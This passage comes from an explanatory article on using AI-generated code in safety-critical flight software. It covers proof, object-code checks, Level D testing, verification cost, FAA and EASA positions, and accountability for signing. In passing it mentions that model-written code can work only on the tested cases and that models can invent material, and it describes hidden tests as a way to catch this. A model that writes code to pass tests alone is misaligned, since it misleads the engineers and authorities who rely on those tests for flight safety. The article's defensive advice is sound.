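**Analysis and proof.** Suitable properties to check include "no calculation overflows", "the count never exceeds 21" and "the autopilot disconnects only after 21 disagreements in a row". People have to read these properties and the assumptions behind them. For teams that use SPARK instead of C, AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* advertises a product that combines model-written code with SPARK proofs and with links to requirements.

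**Object code.** Once the source has passed these checks, the usual Level A checks follow, because the compiler can introduce the same errors as in handwritten code. If the company studied its compiler using code samples, model-written code is more likely to contain constructs the samples didn't cover, since the company's own programmers may know which ones were covered. The coding-rule checker should therefore reject any construct that wasn't in the samples.

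After a change, the team has to work out which checks to repeat, so it should ask the model for the smallest possible edit and compare the old and new versions line by line.

### What changes at Level D

If source review is not required, the tests on the executable become much more important, because no reviewer would notice code that works only on the tested cases. Keeping some tests hidden and adding many generated inputs would take little effort and help catch such code. Some teams will still want to read the code because they have to maintain it.

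The software's level depends on the effects of a failure, so the company can't choose Level D just because a model wrote the code or review is expensive. If the software shares a computer with more critical programs, the company also has to show that the software can't disturb them, for instance by overwriting their memory or using too much processor time.

### Where a model saves time

Writing the code is a small part of the cost of flight software. Projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development work. At that ratio, even a model that did all the other work for free would cut the total cost by only 12.5 percent.

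To save more, a company would have to speed up verification as well. The FAA gives high priority to research on using language models for software development, testing and tracing requirements. It thinks models might eventually do this work more reliably than people do by hand, but warns that they can invent material or fail to meet some criteria. Daleo (2026) reports in *Bedford* that the FAA's administrator is also considering AI for the agency's own certification work.

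Models can already produce drafts for most of the plan above. They can suggest missing requirements, link code to requirements, propose tests, write properties for a proof tool and fix coding-rule violations. Somebody still has to check each draft. If a company stopped checking model-written tests, for example, it would be relying on unverified output, and by EASA's reasoning it should qualify the tool.

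Other steps depend on people or equipment. Engineers need time to settle the requirements and read code carefully, and a faster model doesn't shorten either task. Tests on the actual flight computer run at that computer's speed, and the authority reviews the evidence on its own schedule.

A model can even increase the cost by writing more code than necessary, because every extra line has to go through all the checks in the plan. A model that solves the airspeed problem in 300 lines could save the company more money than one that writes 500 lines in half the time.

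### Who signs

The FAA's roadmap recommends treating AI as an algorithm or a computer rather than as a human, partly because human-like descriptions obscure who is responsible for safety. Under the roadmap, AI can't be accountable. The people and companies that design and maintain a system are accountable, unless the law assigns that responsibility to someone else.

In the plan above, the engineer who submits the function would sign as its author, and the independent reviewer would sign the review record. The company would answer to the authority for the product and the evidence, including copyright problems that rarely arise with its own programmers. The FAA warns that AI-generated content may contain copyrighted material the company has no permission to use, and technical tests won't reveal that.

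An engineer should sign as the author only if they understand the code. Under the F´ guidelines, contributors should be prepared to explain the logic and design decisions in AI-generated code. If the engineer can't explain why the autopilot disconnects at the 21st disagreement and not the 20th, the function isn't ready for review, even if it passes every test.
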